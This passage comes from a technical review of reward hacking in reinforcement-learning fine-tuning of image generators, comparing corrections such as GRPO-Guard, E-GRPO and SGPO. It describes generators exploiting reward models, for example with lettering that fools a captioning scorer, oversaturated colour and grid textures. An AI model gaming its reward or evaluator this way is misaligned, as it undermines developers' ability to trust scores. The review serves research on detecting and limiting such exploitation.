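GRPO-Guard had the better held-out average in all five cases, at nearly the same reward. On Stable Diffusion, it prevented most of the loss for text rendering but only about a third of the loss for GenEval. GRPO-Guard's runs also used a lower learning rate, which may explain part of the benefit. In a separate comparison on text rendering, correcting only the mean of the ratio slowed the decline considerably.

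PickScore is the only reward in the table learned from human preferences, and when it was the reward, the held-out average rose even without the correction. Wang and colleagues still call this reward hacking because their sample pictures show nearly identical faces and distorted bodies. The held-out scores may not reflect these faults because they also come from models trained to predict what people prefer.

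People compared 100 pairs of pictures on the GenEval and text-rendering tasks and clearly preferred those from GRPO-Guard, for image quality and overall. The comparison did not include PickScore, so it doesn't show whether the correction helps with a learned preference reward.

A supplement to *GRPO-Guard* tests a KL penalty on the text task. The penalty slowed Flow-GRPO considerably, and GRPO-Guard had the better held-out score when both methods used the penalty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction cannot remove hacking caused by the reward model's errors.

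### Two accounts of the unstable ratio

In *λ-Controlled GRPO*, Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) trace the falling ratios, their spread and the uneven clipping to $\lambda$ alone. They also show that the exact ratio has a mean of 1 however far the policy moves, but its median, $e^{-\lambda/2}$, falls as $\lambda$ grows. When $\lambda$ is large, most ratios are far below 1, and a few very large ones keep the mean at 1.

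GRPO-Guard reports that the mean ratio itself falls below 1. This happens because the software averages the log-probability over the $D$ numbers representing a picture instead of adding them up, which amounts to taking the $D$-th root of the ratio. The root shrinks the enormous values that would otherwise keep the mean at 1. It doesn't change which ratios are above 1, so GRPO-Guard's point about the upper limit still holds. Averaging also explains why Flow-GRPO needs a clip width of only 0.0001, since its ratios typically stay within 0.001 of 1.

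Wang, Priye and colleagues checked the theory on a tiny debugging version of Stable Diffusion 3. At the last denoising step, their estimate of $\lambda$ predicted an average log-ratio of −0.0027, matching the measured value. They criticise GRPO-Guard for recentring the ratios after instability appears instead of deriving the correction from the sampler. This criticism seems unfair, because the squared term that GRPO-Guard adds back is exactly $\lambda/2$, so both methods centre the ratio in the same way.

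The methods differ in how they scale the corrected ratios. GRPO-Guard's ratios still spread out as the policy moves, so clipping becomes more frequent. λ-Controlled GRPO divides by the predicted standard deviation and sets the spread equal to the clip width. Under a normal distribution, about 16% of ratios then fall beyond each limit. Clipping is balanced but no longer depends on how far the policy has moved, so the method separately reduces the weight of any step whose $\lambda$ exceeds a budget.

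Wang, Priye and colleagues report higher text accuracy and a higher preference reward than with the strongest earlier correction they tested. They trained on both quantities, so the gains are evidence of better optimisation but provide little evidence about reward hacking.

### Which denoising steps should receive credit

Both corrections still assign the finished picture's advantage to every denoising step. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *E-GRPO* that this wastes effort on late steps. Random noise added early leads to clearly different pictures, while noise added late changes so little that reward models can hardly tell the results apart. The score differences from late noise are similar to those from adding 10% random noise to a finished picture. Group normalisation would still turn these differences into full-size advantages.

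FLUX was trained with HPS-v2.1 as the reward and 16 denoising steps, in runs that differed in which steps were updated. The CLIP score was not part of the reward.

| Steps trained | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX) | 0.311 | 0.388 |
| First 4 | 0.370 | 0.348 |
| First 8 | 0.391 | 0.355 |
| Last 8 | 0.357 | 0.381 |
| All 16 | 0.366 | 0.359 |

The first eight steps raised the reward most, so E-GRPO trains only those. It also merges consecutive steps that add little noise into one larger random step, and keeps the other steps deterministic while exploring that one. The samples in each group then differ because of a single random step, which makes it clearer what produced their scores.

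Training the early steps also lowered the CLIP score more, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. Some of that drop could come from the larger rise in reward. It is fairer to compare the runs on the last eight steps and on all 16, because their rewards are close (0.357 and 0.366). Training only the late steps lowered the CLIP score by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for all steps. This is one run per setting with one held-out measure, but it suggests that the steps that can raise a reward most are also the steps where a policy can exploit it most.

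Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, blame reward hacking on giving every denoising step the same final reward, and recommend keeping the preference reward out of the early steps. Their method, stage-guided per-step optimisation (SGPO), divides denoising into three stages using the noise level and changes in the predicted picture's CLIP score. In the first stage, the policy earns reward for moving away from the initial noise. Only in the middle stage does it get the preference reward, along with a bonus for exploration. In the last stage, it loses reward for departing from the original model's output for the same prompt.

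Yan and colleagues trained several methods on Stable Diffusion v1.5 until the reward, an aesthetic score, approached 6.0. This is a good design because it compares side effects at a similar reward. DDPO with SGPO had a PickScore of 21.56 and a diversity score of 0.653, compared with 20.99 and 0.601 for ordinary DDPO and 21.29 and 0.646 for the original model. FID, a distance between two sets of pictures, was 49 with SGPO and 95 without it.

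The result doesn't isolate the effect of moving the preference reward, because SGPO's last stage also rewards staying close to the original model, much as a reference penalty does. The paper gives no FID for the original model, which suggests that FID was measured against that model's pictures. If so, the last-stage reward directly favours a low FID.

A separate test with PickScore as the reward gave similar results. Using only the middle-stage reward raised the aesthetic score from 5.31 to 5.73 but left the CLIP score at 0.239. Adding the last stage raised the CLIP score to 0.244 and left the aesthetic score unchanged. In a user study, people usually preferred SGPO's pictures to those from Flow-GRPO on FLUX and from DDPO on SDXL, but the study tested the method as a whole.

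The two papers agree that uniform credit is a poor choice but disagree about the early steps. Their aims differ, since E-GRPO chose its steps for the highest reward while SGPO was designed to limit side effects. Some of the disagreement may also come from how they divide the steps, because E-GRPO's first eight could include much of what SGPO calls the middle stage. Yan and colleagues also expect preference training in the late steps to cause overfitting, whereas E-GRPO's late-step run kept more of its CLIP score than any other run. To settle this, researchers would need to train the early, middle and late steps separately to the same reward and ask people to compare the pictures.

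Liu and colleagues survey several other ways to assign credit. G²RPO adds noise at only one randomly chosen step per training iteration, so differences in score must come from that step. TreeGRPO branches partway through denoising and compares pictures that share the same beginning. DenseGRPO predicts a finished picture from each intermediate one and credits every step with the change in predicted score. The reward model must then score rough predictions that may look quite unlike its training pictures, which could introduce new errors.

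More accurate credit assignment makes policy updates more precise at raising the reward, whether or not the reward is right. In the GRPO-Guard experiments on text rendering, a reweighting rule from the credit-assignment method TempFlow-GRPO made the reward rise faster, but the held-out score also began to fall much earlier.

### Policy gradients and backpropagation

According to earlier work on large-scale reinforcement learning for diffusion models, policy gradients are less prone to reward hacking than backpropagation through the reward model. This is plausible because, with policy gradients, the model learns only from pictures it has sampled, but the advantage may not last. Each update changes what the model samples next, and GRPO can magnify even a small bias in the scores.

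The scores Xue and colleagues report for their policy gradient and ReFL show how much each method raised the reward, but not which one exploited it more.

Policy-gradient methods also differ widely. In Yan and colleagues' comparison at similar aesthetic scores, DDPO had an FID of 95 and DPOK, a policy-gradient method with a KL penalty, had 63. The result of a comparison with backpropagation could therefore depend on which policy-gradient method is used and whether both sides use a penalty. A fair test would start both approaches from the same generator and reward model, stop them at the same reward, and have people judge the pictures. Without such a test, the claim is a reasonable hypothesis, but it doesn't justify monitoring a policy-gradient run less closely.

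## Saturated colour, malformed objects and stray lettering

Policy-gradient training has produced visible faults in still images, such as oily surfaces and human faces in scenes that should have none. Most of the evidence is a few pictures that researchers chose to publish. Held-out scores also fell in some runs. In the four best-documented studies, though, nobody counted how often a fault appeared before and after training, or asked people to judge it.

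### Noise and lettering in the DDPO experiments

The earliest examples come from an appendix on over-optimisation by Black and colleagues, who trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 with DDPO in 2023, using PPO-style clipping and no KL penalty. One of their rewards was the size of the compressed picture file, which the policy increased by adding noise. The reward did not measure whether the picture still showed an animal, and the noise eventually replaced the animal entirely.

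The other example involves a learned scorer. The vision-language model LLaVA generated a short description of each picture, and the reward was how closely that description matched the prompt in meaning, as measured by BERTScore with the prompt as the reference text. The prompts asked for a certain number of animals. One published picture shows eight turtles under the lettering "sixx ttutttas". Black and colleagues explain that LLaVA misread such lettering as the requested number. A description that repeats this number matches the prompt, so a picture with the wrong number of turtles can earn a high reward, even if the lettering is misspelled. Researchers call it a typographic attack when writing inside a picture changes a model's description of what the picture shows. The appendix doesn't record how often lettering appeared or how much it raised the reward.

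The same scorer may have caused a milder change of style. When the prompts described animals doing human activities, such as washing dishes, nearly all the pictures became more cartoon-like during training, although cartoon style was not part of the reward. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator's original training data may have contained mostly cartoons of such scenes, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. Only the second explanation involves a bias in the scorer. The pictures also followed their prompts much better after training, so the change is more a side effect of successful training than a clear case of reward hacking.

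In a separate experiment, Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on ImageReward with four prompts. They then scored 50 pictures per prompt with the LAION aesthetic predictor, which they had not used as the reward. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score dropped within 25,000 reward queries. They considered this over-optimisation mild, and their sample pictures from 20,000 queries still looked good. In their main experiments, they took sample pictures from the last checkpoint before each model began to deteriorate, so those pictures can't show how common the later faults were.

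*PRDP* (2024) reports a more complete failure with the LAION predictor as the reward. The prompts were 45 common animal names, and a policy trained using DDPO without a KL penalty stopped following them. The predictor does not take the prompt as input. In the same test, a KL-regularised method still produced images that matched their prompts.

### Oily and over-saturated pictures from HPS

In 2025 Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS-v2.1 using GRPO without a KL penalty. They illustrate the resulting oily look with pictures for one prompt, "A photo of cup". In another series, also from one prompt, a blue sports car gains brighter tones and richer detail over 300 training iterations.

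They added the CLIP score as a second reward to keep the pictures natural. Because the two scores have different scales, they normalised each one separately and added the resulting advantages. With both rewards, FLUX reached an HPS of 0.343, compared with 0.372 when trained on HPS alone. Its GenEval score was 0.687, compared with 0.561 for HPS alone and 0.659 for the original model. Since GenEval was not a reward, this is good evidence that the CLIP reward repaired the loss in prompt-following. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, where HPS alone had not caused such a loss, adding CLIP left GenEval almost unchanged (0.522 compared with 0.521).

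It is less clear why the pictures also looked more natural, because CLIP measures how well a picture matches a text, not how realistic it is. One possible reason is that CLIP, according to Ba and colleagues, penalises unprompted detail, which would include the extra detail that training on HPS adds. Or CLIP may simply have weakened the influence of HPS. A run on HPS alone, stopped at a score of 0.343, would show how oily the pictures are by that point.

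Zhang and colleagues provide a partial test of these explanations. They trained FLUX with E-GRPO for 300 iterations, again without a KL penalty, and compared it with DanceGRPO, BranchGRPO, MixGRPO, TempFlow-GRPO and G²RPO. The table gives scores for each method when trained with HPS-v2.1 alone and with HPS-v2.1 and CLIP together as rewards. They did not use ImageReward as a training reward.

| Method | HPS alone: HPS | HPS alone: CLIP | HPS alone: ImageReward | Both rewards: HPS | Both rewards: CLIP | Both rewards: ImageReward |
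|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.311 | 0.388 | 1.09 | 0.311 | 0.388 | 1.09 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.353 | 0.375 | 1.23 | 0.331 | 0.389 | 1.13 |
| BranchGRPO | 0.358 | 0.365 | 1.31 | 0.342 | 0.384 | 1.24 |
| MixGRPO | 0.378 | 0.358 | 1.27 | 0.363 | 0.399 | 1.44 |
| TempFlow-GRPO | 0.382 | 0.357 | 1.26 | 0.310 | 0.388 | 1.11 |
| G²RPO | 0.385 | 0.355 | 1.31 | 0.377 | 0.400 | 1.49 |
| E-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.355 | 1.32 | 0.382 | 0.401 | 1.49 |

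When HPS was the only reward, methods that raised HPS more generally had larger drops in CLIP score. The drop therefore seems to depend more on how much training raised HPS than on the algorithm. But ImageReward rose in every run, so anyone using it as the only held-out score would have seen no sign of a fault.

TempFlow-GRPO trained on HPS alone and E-GRPO trained on HPS and CLIP both ended at an HPS of 0.382, but E-GRPO scored higher on ImageReward (1.49 compared with 1.26) and PickScore (0.237 compared with 0.231). The algorithms differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of CLIP, but it suggests that adding CLIP does more than limit the rise in HPS.

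Zhang and colleagues describe the pictures from training with HPS alone as the reward as overly saturated. This fits HPS's measured preference for saturated colour. But neither they nor Xue and colleagues measured the saturation of their pictures before and after training, although a short program can compute it from the pixels.

Adding CLIP did not remove every fault. Zhang and colleagues print failure cases in which human faces or humanoid shapes appear in scenes that shouldn't contain any, such as a jellyfish sleeping in a space station pod or alien plants in front of mythical mountains. They say this happens occasionally and attribute it to biases in the reward models, but they don't give a rate or test which bias is responsible. The E-GRPO run with both rewards beat the original FLUX on all four automatic scores, so the fault can't be seen in its averages.

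The most likely explanation is that human faces influence preference votes. HPS-v2.1 was one of the models that gave higher scores to photographs of more attractive faces, but that experiment compared one face with another and didn't test whether adding a face to an empty landscape raises the score. This would be simple to test by editing faces into pictures that have none and scoring both versions with the original prompt.

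Researchers also disagree about when strong colour is a fault. *AdaGRPO* (2026), which modifies Flow-GRPO and similar algorithms, shows pictures from training on HPS-v3 and praises their "vivid glowing elements" and realistic reflections as added richness. Xue and colleagues describe samples from the same kind of training as oily. Some users may want brighter pictures, especially for fantasy art. To find when stronger colour stops improving the pictures, researchers would have to show people pictures from successive checkpoints and ask which they prefer, separately for photographs and illustrations.

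### Janus-Pro trained on four rewards

In 2026, Hong and colleagues carried out the broadest comparison of rewards. They trained the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards: HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM, and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. They don't name the optimiser, but it was probably GRPO, because the training prompts come from T2I-R1, an earlier project that used it.

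They followed each run with several scores that were not its reward. The table lists the changes they report for the smaller model.

| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, LAION aesthetic score | Grounding DINO, ORM |
| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | HPS, LAION aesthetic score, DeQA |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, LAION aesthetic score, DeQA |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Moderate, steadier gains | No clear drop reported |

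PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore showed no consistent upward trend under any reward. VQAScore uses a vision-language model to check a picture against its prompt. PickScore is the most informative of the three for the HPS run because, like HPS, it is a version of CLIP retrained on human choices, so a real improvement in what people like should have raised both scores. In the 7-billion-parameter version, training on Grounding DINO also raised the ORM score, presumably because both scorers check for the objects in the prompt.

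The curves for the HPS run stop at step 1,200 because the run's scores began to collapse soon afterwards. Hong and colleagues do not specify whether HPS also collapsed. If it did, training broke down at the end of the run, since reward hacking would have kept HPS high. The first 1,200 steps are better evidence of hacking, because HPS rose while the detector and ORM scores fell.

Sample pictures look different for each type of reward. Training on HPS produced vibrant backgrounds and over-saturated colours, but objects were placed less accurately. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simpler, less varied and less realistic scenes with the objects in the centre. These scorers reward recognisable objects, so a plain scene probably helps the score, while a richer background adds nothing to it. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) treats white backgrounds as another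 sign of reward hacking. Its sample pictures, which come from DiffusionNFT rather than PPO or GRPO, show fewer white backgrounds with an adaptive KL penalty.

Combining HPS with Grounding DINO did not remove the saturation. Hong and colleagues found that training still favoured gains in HPS. Tied detector scores, which were common in their diagnostic test of clean and flawed pictures, may be part of the reason. When all the rollouts for a prompt get the same detector score, HPS alone determines their ranking, so the update favours the strong colour that HPS rewards.

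The researchers also tested the finished models on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o scores images on consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. Its prompts require some world knowledge. For example, an image for "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should show mooncakes. The scores below combine the results for the smaller and larger models.

| Reward | 1B: consistency | 1B: realism | 1B: aesthetics | 7B: consistency | 7B: realism | 7B: aesthetics |
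|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Janus-Pro) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

For the larger model, training on HPS raised the aesthetic score by 0.10 and lowered realism by 0.07, with a small loss of consistency. This fits the view that the reward favours attractive pictures over believable ones. A second benchmark, which uses fine-tuned models as judges, gave similar results, with HPS training lowering the larger model's scores for both perceived quality and match with the prompt.

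For the smaller model, by contrast, every reward raised all three WISE marks, and even HPS improved realism, from 0.355 to 0.452. The smaller model started with much poorer pictures, so training may have removed more bad ones than it added. Training on Grounding DINO lowered the LAION aesthetic score in the training curves but raised GPT-4o's aesthetic mark from 0.379 to 0.440. The benchmark prompts differ from the training prompts, and the two scores may measure different aspects of aesthetic quality.

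Hong and colleagues don't state which checkpoint from the HPS run they tested, and a model from step 1,000 could give very different results from one at step 3,000. Every judge in these comparisons is also a model, so the scores may be biased. The finding that HPS made the larger model's pictures less realistic is credible, but people still need to confirm it.

### Distorted, duplicated and fused objects

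Some faults appeared under all four rewards. Hong and colleagues show images of tennis rackets with impossible shapes, duplicated limbs, objects with overlapping outlines, and a human body merged with a bear's head. They call this a universal pattern of reward hacking, in which the policy earns higher scores without learning to draw coherent objects.

The blind spots that the diagnostic test found in HPS, Grounding DINO and ORM could easily explain such faults. A detector may still find both a person and a bear in a picture that fuses them, and a second outline around a cow may not lower its confidence in detecting the cow.

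A reward model's failure to detect a fault doesn't by itself make the fault more common. Under the tilt formula, if a clean picture and a flawed one get the same score, training doesn't change their relative frequency. When Grounding DINO's scores did differ, they usually favoured the clean picture, so training on those scores should have reduced such faults slightly, unless clean pictures were at a disadvantage for some other reason. To show that training made malformed objects more common, the researchers would have to compare how often such objects appear in pictures from the original Janus-Pro and from the trained versions. Their main set of sample pictures compares rewards and includes none from the original model.

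Measurements suggest that the faults mostly persisted. None of the four rewards meaningfully raised the ArtifactReward score during training, so training failed to remove the artifacts rather than adding more. Hong and colleagues also used EvalAlign, a benchmark whose model-based faithfulness score reflects how accurately a picture's content matches reality.

| Reward | 1B: faithfulness | 7B: faithfulness |
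|---|---|---|
| None (original Janus-Pro) | 0.764 | 0.869 |
| HPS | 0.757 | 0.854 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.783 | 0.896 |
| ORM | 0.756 | 0.861 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.784 | 0.896 |

Faithfulness fell by at most 0.016 under HPS and ORM and rose by up to 0.026 under the other two rewards. These changes are small compared with the gains of up to 0.20 over the original model when the researchers added ArtifactReward. Those gains show that Janus-Pro could produce more faithful pictures. The drop in realism in the larger HPS-trained model might include some structural damage, but over-saturated colours could explain it equally well.

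Malformed objects are therefore weaker evidence of reward hacking than the drop in detector scores under HPS, because training may only have failed to correct an existing weakness. Stopping early or staying closer to the reference model should help if training creates the fault. But if the reference model already makes malformed objects and the reward does not detect them, staying close to that model preserves them, and the developer needs a reward that detects them.

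### Lettering under text-reading rewards

The stray lettering in the turtle picture appeared because LLaVA could read it. Other rewards are designed to score text. To train a generator to write requested words in a picture, developers run optical character recognition (OCR) software on the picture and compare the characters it finds with the requested ones. A typical reward of this kind counts only correct characters, so the look of the lettering and the rest of the picture don't affect the score.

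Large, plain, high-contrast letters are usually easier for software to read. A picture in which the words on a shop sign fill half the frame could therefore earn a higher reward than one with a normal sign, even though most people would prefer the normal sign. Under GRPO, training should favour large letters most strongly early on, when the software still misreads small letters in some rollouts. Once it reads every rollout correctly, all the rewards in the group are equal and training no longer favours larger letters.

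A high OCR score can't show whether this has happened. *GDRO* (2026) trained generators on OCR and GenEval rewards with an offline method, which doesn't sample new pictures during training. It tracked reward hacking with a corrected score that draws on UnifiedReward, and reports that its method reduces hacking by this measure. It acknowledges that the corrected score can't precisely capture how severe the hacking is. A general quality score may fall because the letters are too large, but also because the background has lost detail or the colours have changed.

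People have compared pictures from generators trained on this type of reward, but they haven't specifically judged the size of the letters. They preferred GRPO-Guard's pictures, which confirms that ordinary Flow-GRPO training had lost some visible quality, but we don't know which fault they disliked. Letter size is easy to measure directly because most OCR software also returns a box around each piece of text. A developer could record the share of the picture inside those boxes at every checkpoint and compare it with the original generator's share for the same prompts.

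## Repeated textures, noise and near-identical images

Training against a visual reward model can cause repetition within a picture, such as a texture or grid that spreads over every surface. It can also make the policy produce nearly the same picture each time it receives a given prompt. A repeated texture is visible in a single sample, but a reward model that scores one picture at a time cannot detect near-identical pictures, because each may look fine on its own.

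### Noise left behind by the sampler

Some of the texture may come from the SDE sampler that Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO use for exploration. The noise it adds provably balances the noise it removes when the steps are infinitely small, but training runs often take only 4 to 16 steps per picture. Wang and Yu (2025) calculated the resulting error in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*.

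At noise level $t$, the network's output gives an estimate $\hat x_0$ of the finished picture and an estimate $\hat x_1$ of the noise. An ordinary step of size $\Delta t$ (positive here) mixes them in the proportions that the sampling schedule sets:

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = \big(1-(t-\Delta t)\big)\,\hat x_0 + (t-\Delta t)\,\hat x_1.$$

The SDE step reduces the weight of the estimated noise and adds a fresh draw $\epsilon$:

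$$x_{t-\Delta t} = \big(1-(t-\Delta t)\big)\,\hat x_0 + \Big(t-\Delta t-\frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta t}{2t}\Big)\hat x_1 + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon.$$

Independent noises combine through their squares, so the total noise level after the step is

$$\sqrt{(t-\Delta t)^2+\frac{(\sigma_t\Delta t)^2}{t}+\Big(\frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta t}{2t}\Big)^2},$$

which is above the scheduled $t-\Delta t$ whenever $\sigma_t$ is above zero. (The calculation treats the network's noise estimate as a full-strength sample of noise.) Take a step from 0.2 to 0.1 with $\sigma_t=0.3$, DanceGRPO's default. The noise level should be 0.1 afterwards but is 0.122. If the step to 0.1 were a tenth as long, the level would be 0.1005. The final step, from 0.1 to 0, should leave no noise but leaves 0.105. The reward model therefore scores visibly grainy pictures.

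Wang and Yu's corrected sampler, Coefficients-Preserving Sampling (CPS), satisfies two conditions at every step. The estimated picture has exactly the weight that the schedule sets, and the old and new noise together have exactly the scheduled strength. One step is

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = \big(1-(t-\Delta t)\big)\,\hat x_0 + (t-\Delta t)\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\eta\pi}{2}\big)\,\hat x_1 + (t-\Delta t)\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\eta\pi}{2}\big)\,\epsilon,$$

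where $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the noise is new. The squares of the sine and cosine add up to 1, so the total is $t-\Delta t$ for any $\eta$. At the last step it is zero, and the finished picture is clean.

Wang and Yu changed the sampler in existing Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO set-ups and compared the final rewards.

| Generator | Reward | Before training | SDE sampler | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
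| FLUX.1-schnell | PickScore | 21.86 | 23.39 | 23.78 |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | 22.06 | 23.90 | 24.25 |
| FLUX | HPSv2 | 0.304 | 0.364 | 0.377 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | Text rendering | 0.579 | 0.966 | 0.975 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

CPS gave slightly higher rewards in four cases and reached the same GenEval score sooner. These figures are the rewards being optimised, so they show better optimisation but could also reflect more exploitation of the reward model. A clean sampler evidently doesn't prevent such exploitation, since Wang and Yu write that their optimised pictures often contain too much detail, which they regard as a way to "hack" the reward model. In their samples, PickScore seems to add texture, and HPSv2 seems to add fine detail and stronger light and shadow.

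### How noise could become texture

Sampler noise can turn into a learned texture only if the reward model rewards some of it. Wang and Yu claim only that noisy pictures get inaccurate scores, which mislead training. Liu and colleagues suggest in their GRPO survey that a reward model may score the noise as if it were texture detail. Adding noise to clean pictures and rescoring them would test this, but Wang and Yu did not do so. In the experiment with graded edits, strong blur raised the PickScore score, which is evidence against PickScore rewarding noise. A reward model might also have learned to reward unnatural patterns if its training data contained hidden noise or poisoned examples, as Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking.

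The excess noise also has the same strength in every rollout of a group, so GRPO's comparison within the group leaves only the differences between one noise pattern and another. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL*, show what the update does with those differences. At the start of an update, before any clipping, the gradient for a step is

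$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\hat A\,\Big(\frac{\partial \mu_\theta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\xi\Big],$$

where $\mu_\theta$ is the mean that the network predicts for the next picture, $\xi$ is the noise that the sampler drew, and $\hat A$ is the rollout's advantage. Noise from a high-scoring rollout pulls the predicted mean towards itself, and noise from a low-scoring rollout pushes it away. If the reward model consistently prefers a grainy pattern, the network learns to draw the grain itself, and the grain remains when the developer switches to a noise-free sampler.

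Policy gradients learn useful changes in the same way, so the formula shows how a model could learn to add texture, but not that it does. The experiments provide better evidence. Tan and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS-v2.1 with several algorithms and measured the edge sharpness and noise of the resulting images. Edge sharpness is the variance of the output of a filter that responds to edges, and noise is what remains in smooth areas after filtering. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B also rated unnatural sharpening, irrelevant detail and grid patterns, each from 0 (none) to 5 (extreme). The last column is the mean of those three ratings.

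| Training | HPS | Edge sharpness | Noise | Grid rating | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX) | 0.312 | 977 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| DDPO | 0.313 | 3,895 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1.87 |
| DDPO with their method | 0.324 | 1,028 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| MixGRPO | 0.361 | 3,900 | 2.65 | 0.79 | 2.21 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.353 | 5,348 | 2.10 | 0.68 | 2.04 |
| DanceGRPO with their method | 0.348 | 1,421 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 1.26 |

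In the DDPO run, the most revealing one, the model's rating of artifacts nearly tripled while HPS hardly moved. If the policy had learned to add texture because it raised the reward, HPS should have risen too. The training procedure itself seems to have roughened the pictures, which is a fault but hardly counts as reward hacking. In the MixGRPO and DanceGRPO runs, HPS and the artifacts rose together, so the reward model's preferences may have contributed.

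### Reducing the artifacts

DGPO, the method in the table, has two parts, one of which changes how a group of rollouts starts. DanceGRPO starts all rollouts in a group from the same noise, which largely fixes their composition, so the policy learns about local detail but very little about composition.

Tan and colleagues tested this by giving each rollout its own starting noise. HPS reached 0.326, compared with 0.353 for shared noise. The CLIP score was 0.375, compared with 0.361 for shared noise and 0.388 for the original FLUX. This comparison is unfair to shared noise, because that run was also more strongly optimised. A third run alternated between the two, using separate noise for a quarter of the iterations. It reached an HPS of 0.349, almost the same as with shared noise, but matched the prompt better, with a CLIP score of 0.376.

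DGPO also penalizes inconsistent predictions. A flow model can predict the finished picture directly from any intermediate one. The penalty is the squared distance between the current policy's prediction at one step and an earlier version's prediction at the next, cleaner step. It applies only once the noise level has fallen to 0.6, because predictions from noisier pictures are unreliable.

The GRPO survey calls this method ConsistentRFT and credits it with a 49% reduction in "perceptual hallucination". That figure matches the average of four relative reductions from DanceGRPO to DanceGRPO with DGPO:

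- 73% in edge sharpness
- 51% in high-frequency content
- 16% in ringing around edges
- 56% in noise

An average of such different quantities means little by itself, and sharp edges can be good detail. The vision-language model's mean rating fell by 38%. Because HPS was nearly the same in both runs, weaker optimisation can't explain much of the improvement. Tan and colleagues report that participants in a user study also preferred their method.

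However, the two kinds of measurement can disagree. When Tan and colleagues stopped DanceGRPO early, edge sharpness fell by a third, but the vision-language model's rating for unnatural sharpening rose from 2.76 to 3.16. At least one of these measurements is a poor predictor of what people would notice.

### Reports of grid patterns

The April 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues lists artificial textures and high-frequency grids among the signs of reward hacking in image generators. The list covers visual generators in general, so it is not evidence about PPO or GRPO in particular. Backpropagation through the reward model can have similar effects. Hong and colleagues cite DRaFT, which uses this method and whose developers reported that trained models sometimes lost diversity and produced visual patterns specific to the reward.

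There are few measured cases of grids under PPO or GRPO. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 discussion on the DanceGRPO code page, and their own grid ratings are the clearest measurements. These averaged between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale that goes up to 5, so the grids were probably faint or appeared in a minority of pictures. Unnatural sharpening and irrelevant detail were more serious, averaging 2.76 and 2.69 for DanceGRPO.

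### Why the policy settles on one picture

Besides adding grain or grids to individual pictures, a policy can lose variety while every picture stays attractive. This would happen even with a perfect reward model. Eight copies of the highest-scoring picture have a higher average score than eight different pictures with slightly lower scores, so maximising the average does not preserve variety.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe the process by dividing the possible pictures for a prompt into modes, such as different compositions or styles. Mode $k$ has a share $w_k$ of the policy's output and a mean score $\bar r_k$. Under plain reward maximisation, they model the change in its share as

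$$\frac{dw_k}{ds} = w_k\Big(\bar r_k-\sum_j w_j\,\bar r_j\Big),$$

where $s$ is the amount of training. As with the tilt formula, a mode grows only while it scores above the policy's current average.

If a policy starts out drawing elephants from the front and from the side equally often, and the front view scores 0.02 higher, the ratio of front views to side views grows as $e^{0.02s}$. It reaches 10 to 1 at $s=115$ and 100 to 1 at $s=230$. With a smaller score difference, the ratio grows more slowly, but the front view still eventually makes up the whole output, which is also the strong-pressure limit of the tilt formula.

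The equation does not include a KL penalty, which would keep the policy producing some images from each mode. It also does not account for the network's weights being shared across prompts, which may cause a policy to lose variety in many prompts at once, for example by giving every woman the same face.

The loss of variety may also make textures worse, because once all the rollouts for a prompt have the same composition, GRPO still makes full-size updates but bases them only on differences in detail.

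### Measuring the loss of diversity

One way to measure diversity is to compare pictures made for the same prompt. DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgments of visual similarity, gives a distance for each pair, and a low average distance means the pictures look alike.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole sets of pictures. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each picture into a vector of features. For each set, the calculation takes the mean $\mu$ of these vectors and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary together. With the subscripts $r$ for the reference set and $g$ for the generated set, the distance is

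$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

$\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the reference pictures have a standard deviation of 2 and the generated ones have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, the FID is 2.25. The generated set is typical but too uniform, which raises the FID. A lower FID is better as long as the developer wants to match the reference set.

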